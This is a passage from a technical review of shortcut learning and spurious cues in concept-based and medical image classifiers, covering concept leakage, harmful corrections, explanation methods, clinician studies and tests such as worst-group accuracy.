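To find out why, the researchers took each concept they would have corrected and instead supplied the model's own prediction, rounded to yes or no. This leaves the model's yes-or-no answer for each concept unchanged, so any change in accuracy must come from replacing the detailed score with a standard one.

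The clinic with 200 asymmetric moles shows how this exposes leakage. With the ruler concept deleted, the model still reached 90% accuracy because the asymmetry score was 0.9 with a ruler and 0.6 without one. Both scores round to "yes", which is correct for every mole. Replacing them all with 1 therefore changes no asymmetry answer, but it removes the information about the ruler. The model then predicts melanoma for everyone, and accuracy falls to 50%.

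The table shows the results for the robots whose concepts the program replaced, averaged over the three limits on the number of replacements.

| Model and source of concepts | Change with own answers | Change with true values |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, true list | 0.0 points | +25.4 points |
| Concept embedding model, true list | −16.4 points | +18.0 points |
| Bottleneck, labels from CLIP | −11.3 points | −14.7 points |
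| Bottleneck, concepts from a language model | −7.8 points | −7.8 points |
| Bottleneck, words chosen by CLIP | −5.2 points | −5.2 points |

For the last two models, the true values did exactly as much damage as the models' own answers. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models relied on leakage. The procedure may add to the effect, because it sets each replaced score near the top or bottom of its usual range, and such extreme values could cause errors in the label predictor. In either case, the prediction depended on more than whether the concept was present.

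Replacing the concept embedding model's detailed representation lowered its score by 16.4 points, but the true values supplied enough new information to turn that loss into a gain of 18.0. Both columns are necessary because a correction curve shows only the gain.

The researchers found a similar contrast on real skin images. They trained one concept bottleneck model on clinicians' concept labels from Derm7pt and another on automatic labels, then corrected both models' concepts with the true values.

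| Source of concepts | None corrected | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 69.0% | 72.5% | 73.6% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Automatic labels | 69.7% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 68.8% |

The two models are almost equally accurate before correction, so a hospital that compared only their accuracy would have no reason to expect a doctor's corrections to improve one and harm the other. In a single run on 25 bird species, correcting every concept reduced the automatically labelled model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%.

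### Two advisers who are equally accurate

Real advisers make mistakes, so Skirzyński and colleagues also tested corrections from two imperfect advisers. One was a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept. The other was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model from 2025, which judged the concepts from larger versions of the drawings and was right about 80% of the time overall.

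The standard bottleneck recovered 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought when it used the expert's answers, and 11% when it used the language model's. On the true list alone, the language model's corrections lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 points.

The difference in accuracy between the expert and the language model came from their answers about the robots' knees. The bottleneck's predictions needed correction more often for knees than for any other concept, and the language model was right about knees only half the time. The researchers swapped the expert's and the language model's answers about knees and left everything else unchanged. With up to one correction per robot on the true list, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.0% with the expert and rose from 83.9% to 88.5% with the language model.

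An adviser's overall accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how useful its corrections will be. A dermatologist who is excellent at recognising streaks adds nothing if the model already detects streaks well but is poor at detecting the pigment network.

More corrections from the same expert did not improve accuracy either. On the true list, accuracy was 88.6% with at most one correction per robot, 86.6% with up to three and 86.0% with all of them. The program picks the most influential concepts first. After those, an expert who is wrong one time in five probably replaces many scores that were already right.

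Checking concepts also takes time, which Skirzyński and colleagues measured in a separate task. A model uses 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, to classify a completed Sudoku as valid or invalid. It gives an answer only when its confidence is high enough to reach 99% accuracy. Otherwise, a person checks some of the concepts. The work saved is the share of boards the model classifies minus the average share of concepts people check.

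With hard-to-read digits, the standard bottleneck decided 58.8% of boards without human help. When people checked up to three concepts on each remaining board, it decided 70.6% and saved 66.6% of the work. When they checked every concept, it decided 88.5%, but the extra checking offset the gain, so the work saved was still 66.6%.

### A plausible rule that was wrong

People can also build their knowledge into a model by limiting its weights. For example, a doctor might require that streaks never count as evidence against melanoma. Skirzyński and colleagues tested what happens when such a rule is reasonable but mistaken.

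They required the weight on knees to be zero or higher, although the best weight is negative because knees count against a robot being a Glorp. Someone might well choose this rule, since both types of robot can have knees and the detector can't recognise knees. Under the rule, training set the weight to zero, which effectively removed the concept.

The change would have passed the usual checks. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy on test robots before any correction went up. The unrestricted model had learned its weights from true concept values, so it relied on a knee score that was random in practice. Ignoring that score improved accuracy as long as nobody corrected it.

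When people corrected every concept, the ranking reversed. The unrestricted model gained about eight points and finished significantly ahead. The restricted model gained only one or two, because the rule had removed the concept for which human correction was most useful.

A concept that seems useless may be a clinical sign that is badly detected. Such a sign can lower accuracy on new data, as a spurious cue can, and deleting either can raise it. But for a badly detected sign, it is better to improve the detector or have a person check the sign than to delete it.

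### When a true value makes the prediction worse

Verghese and colleagues studied accurate corrections that do harm. Let S be a set of concepts that someone has set to their true values. R_S is the model's average loss on the test data after those corrections, and R_∅ is its average loss with none. The intervention harm is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

A positive value means that the corrections made the model worse on average. Harm is partial when only some concepts have been corrected, which is normal in practice because nobody has time to check hundreds of them.

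This harm has no upper limit, even in models that come arbitrarily close to meeting the two conditions for benign leakage, sufficiency and localisation. The proof uses a model with a side channel whose content makes sense only in combination with the predicted concept.

Suppose a severity score is 1 point for streaks plus 3 points for an ulcer. The model has a concept for streaks but none for ulcers. Its side channel records whether the ulcer's true status matches the model's prediction for streaks. If the prediction is "no streaks" and the side channel holds "match", the model treats the ulcer as absent. This always gives the correct ulcer status, even when the streak prediction is wrong.

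Now take a patient who has streaks and no ulcer, so the true severity is 1. The model has missed the streaks.

| Stage | Streaks | Side channel | Inferred ulcer | Predicted severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | No | Same | No | 0 |
| After correction | Yes | Same | Yes | 4 |

The doctor's correction is accurate, but the side channel still holds "same", which now means there is an ulcer. The error grows from 1 to 3, and the squared error from 1 to 9. If an ulcer counted for more points, the harm would be larger.

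The two conditions limit where a model stores information, but not how the label predictor combines it. Correcting a concept creates a combination of concept and side channel that may never have occurred in training, and the model's response to it can be arbitrary. Verghese and colleagues designed the example to fail, so the theorem shows that such harm is possible, but not how common it is.

### How often it happens, and how much it matters

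The first test for harm used artificial data with five named concepts and between two and fifteen unnamed ones. Having only five named concepts made it possible to test all 120 orders in which a person might correct them. Without special training, in 84% of these orders the model was at some point worse than with no corrections. The more the label depended on the unnamed concepts, the larger the share of harmful orders and the greater the harm after all five corrections.

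Next they used photographs of 200 bird species. They chose 80 different sets of 50 concepts and trained three models on each, all with a side channel. The first had no special protection. The second had an extra training term for the label loss after correcting all 50 concepts, as Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed. The third also had a penalty on each harmful step:

max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

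During training, the program samples a few such steps at random. The penalty can change the side channel and the label predictor, but not the concept detectors.

The researchers tested the models by correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. In the unprotected models, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. After training for the fully corrected state, correcting all 50 lowered it by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the paths to that state still passed through a harmful point. Adding the further penalty reduced this share to 51.4%.

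Most of the harms behind these percentages were tiny. A path counted as harmful if the average loss at any point along it exceeded the starting value by more than 0.00000001. The worst partial harm found in each model averaged 0.0054 without the step penalty and 0.0004 with it.

The loss is cross-entropy, so if every bird were affected equally, a harm of 0.0054 would lower a 60% probability for the right species to about 59.7%. A harm of 0.0004 would lower it to 59.98%, and the unprotected models' harm of 0.0198 would lower it to 58.8%.

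An average can also hide a few serious cases. The test set had 2,374 pictures, so the same 0.0054 could arise if 13 birds fell from 60% to 22% and the rest stayed the same. Whether the harm was spread out or concentrated in a few cases matters a great deal to a doctor correcting one patient's concepts, but the experiment does not show this because it measured harm only as an average over the test set.

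The protection had little effect on accuracy before correction, which was 77.9% for the unprotected models, 78.2% with the first extra term and 78.1% with both. The protected models were slightly worse at detecting concepts. Verghese and colleagues corrected the concepts in random order, whereas a clinician would choose which to check, and they note that some of the partly corrected combinations may be implausible. The rate of harm in a clinic could therefore be higher or lower than in their tests.

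They also suggest a connection with shortcut learning. A label predictor may learn to use accidental links between the side channel and the concept scores, including the detectors' characteristic mistakes. These links help the predictor until someone replaces a concept score with the correct value, at which point they may no longer hold. The bird experiment is consistent with this explanation but did not test it directly.

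### What a correction curve can say about a model's reasons

Correcting a concept's score can change the accuracy curve only if the score was wrong, so the curve is least informative about a model's reliance on the cues that are easiest to detect. For example, Yan and colleagues' detectors for dark corners, rulers and hair made no mistakes on the test pictures, so correcting those scores could hardly affect accuracy, however heavily the model relied on them.

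A rising curve shows that the label predictor responds usefully to at least some true concept values. This matters to a clinician who wants to correct a misread picture, and evidence from a shifted test set would be stronger. The curve does not show whether the detectors find those values in the right part of the picture, because the corrected values replace the detectors' outputs.

A falling accuracy curve is often more revealing. If accurate corrections lower accuracy, and rounding the model's own scores lowers it just as much, the scores probably contained information that their concept names don't describe. That information could be about a ruler, a harmless difference in lighting or a real sign of disease that nobody listed. The curve doesn't show which. Even a model whose scores contain no such extra information can give a ruler the largest weight of any concept on its list.

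## Can clinicians and other users tell which concepts are spurious?

Before removing a cue, somebody has to notice that the model uses it and then decide that it shouldn't. In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers skipped the first step because they had planted the cue or already knew about it. The second step looks easy for rulers but is harder for cues such as hair, surgical ink or the hospital where the picture was taken.

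### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a cue that the user has no reason to suspect. They used hand x-rays that show a child's bone age, knee x-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

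To check what each model had learned, they then added the cue to pictures that the model had not assigned to the chosen class and counted how often its answer switched to that class. A model counted as faulty if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They compared four types of heatmap from both kinds of model, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four types for the bone-age models.

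| Heatmaps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model with a map of the cue alone, pictures with the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty model with sound model, pictures without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty model with sound model, pictures with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the picture contained one, but not the blur. The middle row imitates a user who doesn't know about the cue and inspects ordinary pictures. A high score there means the faulty model looks like a sound one. For the tag, one type of heatmap scored 0.75 and the other three scored below 0.4, so most of the maps differed between the two models. This difference would hardly help a real user, who has only one model and is looking at pictures without the tag.

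The last row concerns false alarms. The sound models ignored the tag, but their heatmaps still moderately resembled those of the faulty models. On the dog photographs, sound models' heatmaps scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to a map of the tag alone, and faulty models' heatmaps scored 0.71 to 0.88. So a bright patch over the tag in those photographs was almost no evidence that the model used it.

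TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a chosen concept, raised fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but struggled with the blur. When they left the spurious cue off the list of concepts to test, the scores for the remaining concepts looked the same in faulty and sound models. Another method, which derives concepts from image segments instead of a supplied list, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

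TCAV's good record on false alarms may not hold in general. Rahman and colleagues applied it to a classifier trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, which had nothing real to learn. The classifier's largest concept effect was 83% of the typical largest effect in real melanoma classifiers, far above the 25% limit they had set in advance.

### Two hundred people and a faulty dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and gave the other group no warning. The table shows the median ratings.

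| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible cue if the user already suspects it, but can't be relied on to reveal an unknown one.

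People who saw TCAV scores gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the sound one, whether or not they had received a warning. The warning lowered both medians by a point, so it may have made people more suspicious in general without helping them tell the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, and the study used pictures of dog breeds, which are a poor substitute for medical images.

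Programs can also search for cues that nobody has suggested. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a search of a classifier that sorts written chest x-ray reports into "finding" and "no finding". The search found that the phrase "chest examination" pushed the classifier towards "no finding". Reports of disease usually name the disease, while normal reports often just mention that the examination showed no problems. When the phrase was added to every report, the share of reports with a finding that the classifier caught fell by 2.2%. With such a search, nobody has to guess the cue, but a person still has to decide what to do with the phrases it returns.

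### Instruments in pictures of the gut

Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, studied a cue they had not planted. They trained a network on 6,678 pictures from inside the digestive tract and 700 everyday photographs to separate abnormal findings from normal ones. It was right on 95.3% of the held-out test pictures and 88.0% of pictures from other collections. Early versions had reacted to black corners and bright reflections, so the researchers cropped the pictures and evened out their contrast before training the final version.

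The researchers compared ordinary heatmaps, TCAV and concept relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through single internal channels of the network and draws a separate heatmap for each. Using concept relevance propagation, they found that channels responding to medical instruments counted towards a prediction of "normal". They suspected a spurious cue, because the presence of an instrument doesn't indicate that a patient is healthy.

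To check, they cut insertion tubes out of some pictures and pasted them into pictures without instruments. Accuracy on abnormal pictures fell from 0.943 to 0.783, while accuracy on normal pictures rose from 0.949 to 0.967. A pasted tube could also lower accuracy on abnormal pictures by hiding part of a lesion. But that can't easily explain the improvement on normal pictures, which have no lesion to hide, so the instruments themselves probably caused much of the change.

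TCAV missed this, finding that polyps mattered but that instruments had no significant effect. Storås and colleagues first describe the instrument result as unsurprising, because instruments appear in both kinds of picture. Only the pasting test showed that TCAV was wrong about instruments. Storås and colleagues suggest that TCAV's linear classifier may have found a skewed direction for "instrument", the fault that Dreyer and colleagues had measured in other networks. Concept relevance propagation has the opposite weakness, since it works only if single channels represent the concept.

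"Instrument" also covered several cues. Instruments marked with the number 20 counted towards "abnormal", and for bright white instruments the most relevant channels did not represent instruments. Another channel, which responded to black edges and text, counted strongly towards "abnormal" even though the images had been cropped. A user who deleted one concept called "instrument" could easily leave some of these cues in place.

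### What the gastroenterologists said

Five experienced gastroenterologists, all familiar with machine learning, filled in a questionnaire about the explanations. Four were in favour of receiving them. The fifth didn't want any during a procedure and thought they were more useful to scientists. Most wanted only one kind of explanation, to keep things simple, but they disagreed about which.

Three of the five doctors liked the TCAV scores, which also seemed to match what the doctors expected. Only two liked the heatmaps from concept relevance propagation, and several found them too complex for the clinic. With five people these counts mean little, but they illustrate how a plausible explanation can mislead. The TCAV scores had missed the instruments, yet they were at least as popular as the heatmaps that had revealed them.

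One doctor objected to judging a model by whether it focuses on the same parts of an image as a doctor would. A model may interpret an image differently and still be right, and doctors might then distrust it for no good reason. The doctors recognised most of the network's internal prototypes as particular findings, conditions or parts of the anatomy. They also thought the prototypes could help developers find unusual images or diseases that need more training data. The doctors gave their opinions in the study but did not edit the network.

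### Clinicians faced with a biased model

A larger trial, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, measured what clinicians do with a faulty model. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was about 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps.

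The researchers also showed the clinicians deliberately biased models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs, where low density is a sign of age. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Clinicians know that pneumonia affects the lungs, so a lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation. They may not have understood the heatmap, or they may have understood it and still been influenced by the prediction. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, too few to reveal a pattern. A concept score labelled "age" might have been clearer than a heatmap highlighting the collarbones, but the trial did not include one.

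The wider evidence on explanations for clinicians is limited. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without help, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps added. The improvement from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

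Dermatologists have had more success with altered pictures. Rahman and colleagues cite an audit by DeGrave and others in which dermatologists examined altered skin images to work out what five classifiers responded to. The classifiers used the pigmentation of the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Nobody had planted those cues, so the dermatologists did discover them, but without a full list of the cues the classifiers used, the audit can't show how many the dermatologists missed.

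### When is a cue spurious?

Once somebody has spotted a cue, people may still disagree about whether to remove it. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that very few machine-learning researchers use that definition. They identify four standards that researchers apply instead:

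- Relevance: the cue should have something to do with the task.
- Generalisability: the cue should still work on new data.
- Human-likeness: a person doing the same task would use the cue.
- Harmfulness: using the cue should not be socially or ethically harmful.

A cue that doesn't meet the causal definition can still be useful, as swelling is for predicting knee arthritis. Bell and Wang's medical example comes from chest x-rays. The technician who takes the x-ray puts a metal token on the patient, and it shows up in a corner of the picture. Technicians at different hospitals place it in slightly different positions. A pneumonia model had learned to use the token because its position indicates the hospital, and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others.

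Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model learns from equal numbers of patients at two hospitals. Pneumonia affects 30% of patients at hospital A and 5% at hospital B. A certain shadow on the x-ray is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. The table shows the probability of pneumonia for a patient with the shadow. The third hospital is new to the model, has a pneumonia rate of 20% and happens to place its tokens as hospital A does.

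| Hospital | Correct probability | Model using the token | Model without the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 63% | 46% |
| B | 17% | 17% | 46% |
| New hospital | 50% | 63% | 46% |

At the first two hospitals, removing the token makes the model worse, and at B it nearly triples the estimated risk. At the new hospital, removal brings the estimate closer to the truth. An expert in lung disease can't tell from the x-rays alone whether to remove the token, because the answer depends on where the model will run. Each hospital could instead remove the token and enter its own pneumonia rate, which would give the right answer at all three.

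Where surgeons mark the lesions they intend to remove, surgical ink can be a good predictor of cancer. But the ink predicts cancer because a doctor already suspects it. A model that uses the ink partly repeats that doctor's opinion, so the model is a poor second opinion even when its accuracy is high.

Hair is harder to classify. It can cover a lesion, and nobody diagnoses melanoma from it. But the amount and type of hair also reflect the patient's age, sex and the part of the body shown, which a dermatologist would consider. By the relevance standard, a user might reject hair and keep body site, although a network given only the photograph may partly infer body site from hair. If the clinic records body site and age, using them directly would be cleaner than relying on hair.

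### What expert labels cost, and where experts disagree

Before experts can judge whether a concept is relevant, they have to agree on whether it is present. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) describes the set of clinical labels that Yan and colleagues later used. Two dermatologists drew up a list of 48 concepts from standard dermatology vocabulary. One dermatologist with six years' experience then checked 3,886 usable pictures against the list, making more than 186,000 yes-or-no decisions. Even so, 26 of the 48 concepts appeared in fewer than 50 pictures from the larger of the two source collections.

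In a first check, another dermatologist saw the existing labels for 323 pictures and accepted 1,056 of the 1,082 (97.6%). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because seeing someone else's answers makes agreement more likely, and accepting or rejecting existing labels doesn't reveal concepts that the first labeller missed.

In a second check, two more dermatologists independently labelled 956 pictures and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. The first check covered about 3.3 labels per picture, so a typical picture lacks roughly 45 of the 48 concepts. If the 94% counts every concept in every picture, a labeller who ticked nothing would have agreed with the original labels about 93% of the time. Agreement on the concepts that are present could therefore be much lower than 94%.

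Daneshjou and colleagues point to size as one source of noise. A flat lesion is a "macule" if it is smaller than one centimetre and a "patch" if it is larger, and labellers have to estimate the size from a photograph. A ruler in the picture would let them measure it. A ruler can therefore be the best evidence for a concept even when it is a spurious cue for the diagnosis, and a model made to ignore rulers entirely would lose a legitimate way to measure the lesion.

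Experts can agree on a label, such as "scar", and still have trouble with its meaning. In a bottleneck model built on these labels, "scar" had a weight of −0.711, which made it one of the strongest signs of a benign lesion. Scars accompany many harmless conditions, but skin cancers that return often appear near the scar from an earlier operation, and some rare skin cancers look like scars. Daneshjou and colleagues think their data contained few such cases. Deleting "scar" would throw away useful information, and keeping it could make the model miss a returning cancer. Collecting pictures of those cancers would be better than either, but users don't have that option when they can only keep or delete concepts.

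SkinCon also records only which concepts are present, not whether a concept should count in a particular diagnosis. Its concepts were chosen because dermatologists already use them, so the list doesn't include rulers or ink.

### Foundation models as judges

Because experts are expensive, some researchers have given the work to foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many tasks. Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, automated nearly every step:

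1. GPT-3, a language model, lists visual concepts that might help with the task.
2. LLaVA, a model that takes pictures and text, describes each training picture in a sentence, and GPT-3 extracts the keywords.
3. The program flags keywords whose correlation with the label exceeds a threshold, such as 0.3, and deletes any concept that resembles them.
4. LLaVA labels every picture for the remaining concepts, and the researchers train a bottleneck model on those labels.

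The words flagged for the task of telling cats from dogs included all four planted cues ("bed", "couch", "bench" and "bike") as well as "leash" and "frisbee", which nobody had planted. The resulting model had a worst-group accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 62.1% for an ordinary network. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 72.6% for an ordinary network and 85.0% for a bottleneck trained on human labels.

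These are good results, but the third step doesn't check whether a keyword is relevant. It flags keywords that correlate strongly with the label, and real signs of disease do too. If LLaVA described melanomas as having "irregular borders", the program would flag the phrase and delete the matching concept. The method is safest when the picture descriptions mostly mention surroundings, as they do for pets on sofas.

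LLaVA's labels were also poor. On Waterbirds, it found 92% of the concepts that human annotators had marked, but its average precision was only 0.21, so the annotators judged most of the concepts it reported to be absent. A model trained on such labels can evidently still avoid the background cue. But its concept scores probably don't measure the concepts they are named after, so a user who inspects them learns less than the model's accuracy suggests.

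Some of the errors themselves came from shortcut learning. When a tin opener lay on a wooden table, LLaVA often labelled the opener as wooden. Kim and colleagues used other models to remove the background first, which reduced the share of tin openers labelled as wooden from 21% to 3%. Correcting two concepts in this way raised worst-group accuracy on that task from 80% to 90%.

GPT-3 and this version of LLaVA are far weaker than the models of late 2026, which probably make fewer such mistakes. But *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes dependence on familiar pairings of objects and backgrounds as an important cause of large vision-language models reporting objects that aren't there. A model that depends on such pairings could approve a spurious cue when used to judge concepts.

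A more capable judge would still need a definition of "spurious", and definitions differ. Enouen and Galhotra test whether a concept is a physical attribute of the object. This works for birds, but in medicine it would count a patient's age or the growth of a mole as spurious. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) counts a feature as spurious if the model relies on it but it rarely occurs with the class in unbiased data. That definition needs no human judge, but somebody has to supply the unbiased data, and surgical ink would not count as spurious wherever surgeons mark most cancers.

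*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) relies on a "teacher" to decide which cues are spurious, by giving feedback on altered pictures that show what would change the model's answer. The teacher doesn't need to know the cue in advance, but the method's success depends on the teacher recognising which changes should matter. The method did better than alternatives on five datasets.

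### Who has edited a model?

Very few studies seem to have had practising clinicians remove a concept from a model themselves, and none of the experiments described here did. In the medical experiments, researchers chose what to remove, used a language model to choose, or relied on existing annotations. Storås and colleagues consulted five specialists, but only about explanations. The dermatologists in DeGrave's audit examined classifiers but did not change them.

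Machine-learning volunteers, computer science students and laypeople took the place of clinicians in editing experiments described earlier. Sometimes the researchers make these judgments themselves. For *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025), they looked at heatmaps for five pictures per category, consulted Wikipedia and ChatGPT, and marked each attribute as belonging to the main object, not belonging to it, or "unsure".

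Almost anyone can see that a branch is not part of a bird, whereas deciding whether a scar or a patch of hair should count towards melanoma takes medical training. But a dermatologist may know little about how the training pictures were collected, and a cue such as a metal token is suspicious mainly because of how hospitals use it. The simulated rule about robots' knees, which was plausible but wrong, suggests that subject expertise alone won't prevent bad edits. A clinic might do better to have a doctor and someone who knows the data decide together, though none of these studies tested such a pair.

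## Which tests show what a model relies on?

After trying to remove a cue, researchers have to check whether the model still uses it. They use four kinds of test. Tests of behaviour measure how accurate the model is on particular kinds of pictures. The others measure how much the model relies on a feature, how plausible an explanation seems to a person, or how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model's output.

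*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* measures all four, under slightly different names. Many other tests exist. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) covers 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations and sorts their measures into 41 groups.

### Two classifiers with equal accuracy

An invented test set has pictures of 100 melanomas and 100 benign moles. Irregular moles and rulers each appear in 90 of the melanoma pictures and 10 of the benign ones, and the two features are independent within each diagnosis. A lesion classifier predicts melanoma whenever the mole is irregular, and a ruler classifier does so whenever there is a ruler.

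| Pictures | Number | Lesion classifier correct | Ruler classifier correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, ruler | 90 | 81 | 90 |
| Melanoma, no ruler | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Benign, ruler | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Benign, no ruler | 90 | 81 | 90 |
| All | 200 | 180 | 180 |

Both classifiers have an ordinary accuracy of 90%.

### Behaviour: accuracy on chosen pictures

Suppose a shifted test set reverses the link, so that 10 of the 100 melanomas and 90 of the 100 benign moles have a ruler. The ruler classifier is then correct on 20 of the 200 pictures, or 10%. If half the pictures in each class have a ruler, it scores 50%. The lesion classifier scores 90% on both test sets.

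This test needs pictures in which the link is different, either newly collected or rearranged as in ConfDerm. These pictures may also be easier or harder for other reasons. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) include a useful control for this in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They trained sound classifiers on clips in which a target sound always came with another sound, such as birdsong with wind. They tested each classifier on clips with and without the second sound, and averaged its recall on target clips and its recall on other clips.

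For birdsong, recall fell from 0.889 with wind to 0.713 without it. But a control classifier trained on birdsong without wind also scored higher on the windy clips, 0.845 compared with 0.762, so nearly half of the fall could come from the windy clips being easier. For the sound of liquid with women's speech, recall fell from 0.847 to 0.579, while the control scored 0.829 on both sets, so the speech is a much more likely cause. The classifier trained on dogs with ticking clocks lost no recall when the clocks were absent, which shows that a cue in the training data does not always become a shortcut.

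Worst-group accuracy uses the ordinary test set but divides it by label and cue:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct predictions in g / pictures in g)

The lesion classifier scores 90% in all four groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 90%, while the ruler classifier's is 0%. This test needs no new pictures, but someone has to label the cue in every test picture. The groups that matter most are also often small. If a test set has only ten pictures of melanomas without a ruler, each picture changes that group's accuracy by ten points.

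*Inference Dynamics* (2026) also reports cue-aligned accuracy, which is accuracy on only the pictures where cue and label agree. In the example, these are the 180 pictures that show either a melanoma with a ruler or a benign mole without one. The lesion classifier gets 162 of them right, or 90%, and the ruler classifier gets 100%. Reporting this figure before and after an edit helps show whether the edit made the model misclassify pictures it previously got right.

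Worst-group accuracy can be much lower than ordinary accuracy on real photographs. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a model with 98.9% ordinary accuracy and 66.5% worst-group accuracy on pictures with two shortcuts. Correcting for one shortcut raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4% or 85.8%, depending on the shortcut, and correcting for both raised it to 98.2%. Forming all the groups required labels for both shortcuts.

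A good worst-group score also depends on which pictures are in the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method's score dropped by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed. The score measures reliance only indirectly, because a model can do better on the minority group through memorisation or better calibration while depending on the cue as much as before (Mohammad and Younis, *HullProbe*, 2026).

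### Reliance: hiding everything but the lesion or the cue

A more direct test covers part of each picture. If only the lesion is visible, the ruler classifier never finds a ruler, calls every mole benign and scores 50%. If only the ruler is visible, the lesion classifier does the same. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* subtracts one accuracy from the other to get the foreground preference:

Φ = accuracy with only the relevant part − accuracy with only the cue

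| Classifier | Whole picture | Only lesion visible | Only ruler visible | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 90% | 90% | 50% | +40 points |
| Ruler | 90% | 50% | 90% | −40 points |

The test requires an outline of the relevant part of every image, such as a lesion, and a cue that lies outside that outline. It shows what is sufficient for the model to reach the right answer. It works badly when the cue is a colour cast over the whole image, because the cast also covers the lesion.

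Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied this kind of test to 93,203 chest x-rays and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. They made five versions of each collection: whole pictures, pictures without the relevant region, pictures with only that region, and the last two again with a rectangle in place of the region's exact outline, to hide its shape. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all five.

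Networks trained and tested on x-rays without the lungs, the relevant region, still detected disease well, even when the rectangle hid much of the picture. Their lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's sex, birth year and the x-ray view reached 0.60 on pneumonia, so the area outside the lungs held more information about the disease than those three facts.

As with the hidden skin lesions, the networks trained on whole x-rays are better evidence of what a normal model uses. For all five conditions, they did better on x-rays without lungs than on x-rays with only lungs. With only the exact outline of the lungs visible, they did about as well as guessing, or worse, on three of the five.

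Some of what remained was legitimate evidence. An enlarged heart, one of the conditions, is still visible when only the lungs are hidden, and fluid around the lungs can extend past their outline. To see how much of this evidence a doctor could use, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read a sample of the altered pictures. The resident found only 2 of the 35 cases in pictures without lungs, one of them an enlarged heart. This suggests that the networks used something other than ordinary medical signs, but the test had only one reader, who also found some of the whole x-rays hard to judge without knowing the view.

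Some of the accuracy lost on x-rays showing only the lungs may be due to these images looking very different from the training images, rather than to the network relying little on the lungs. The network's internal features for the lung-only images had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 to those for the whole x-rays, compared with 0.90 for x-rays without lungs.

The results on eye photographs seemed reassuring at first. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and particularly from how large the cup inside the disc is relative to the disc itself. The table gives the AUC of networks trained and tested on the same version of the photographs.

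| Visible part | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.68 |
| All but the disc | 0.58 |
| All but a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |
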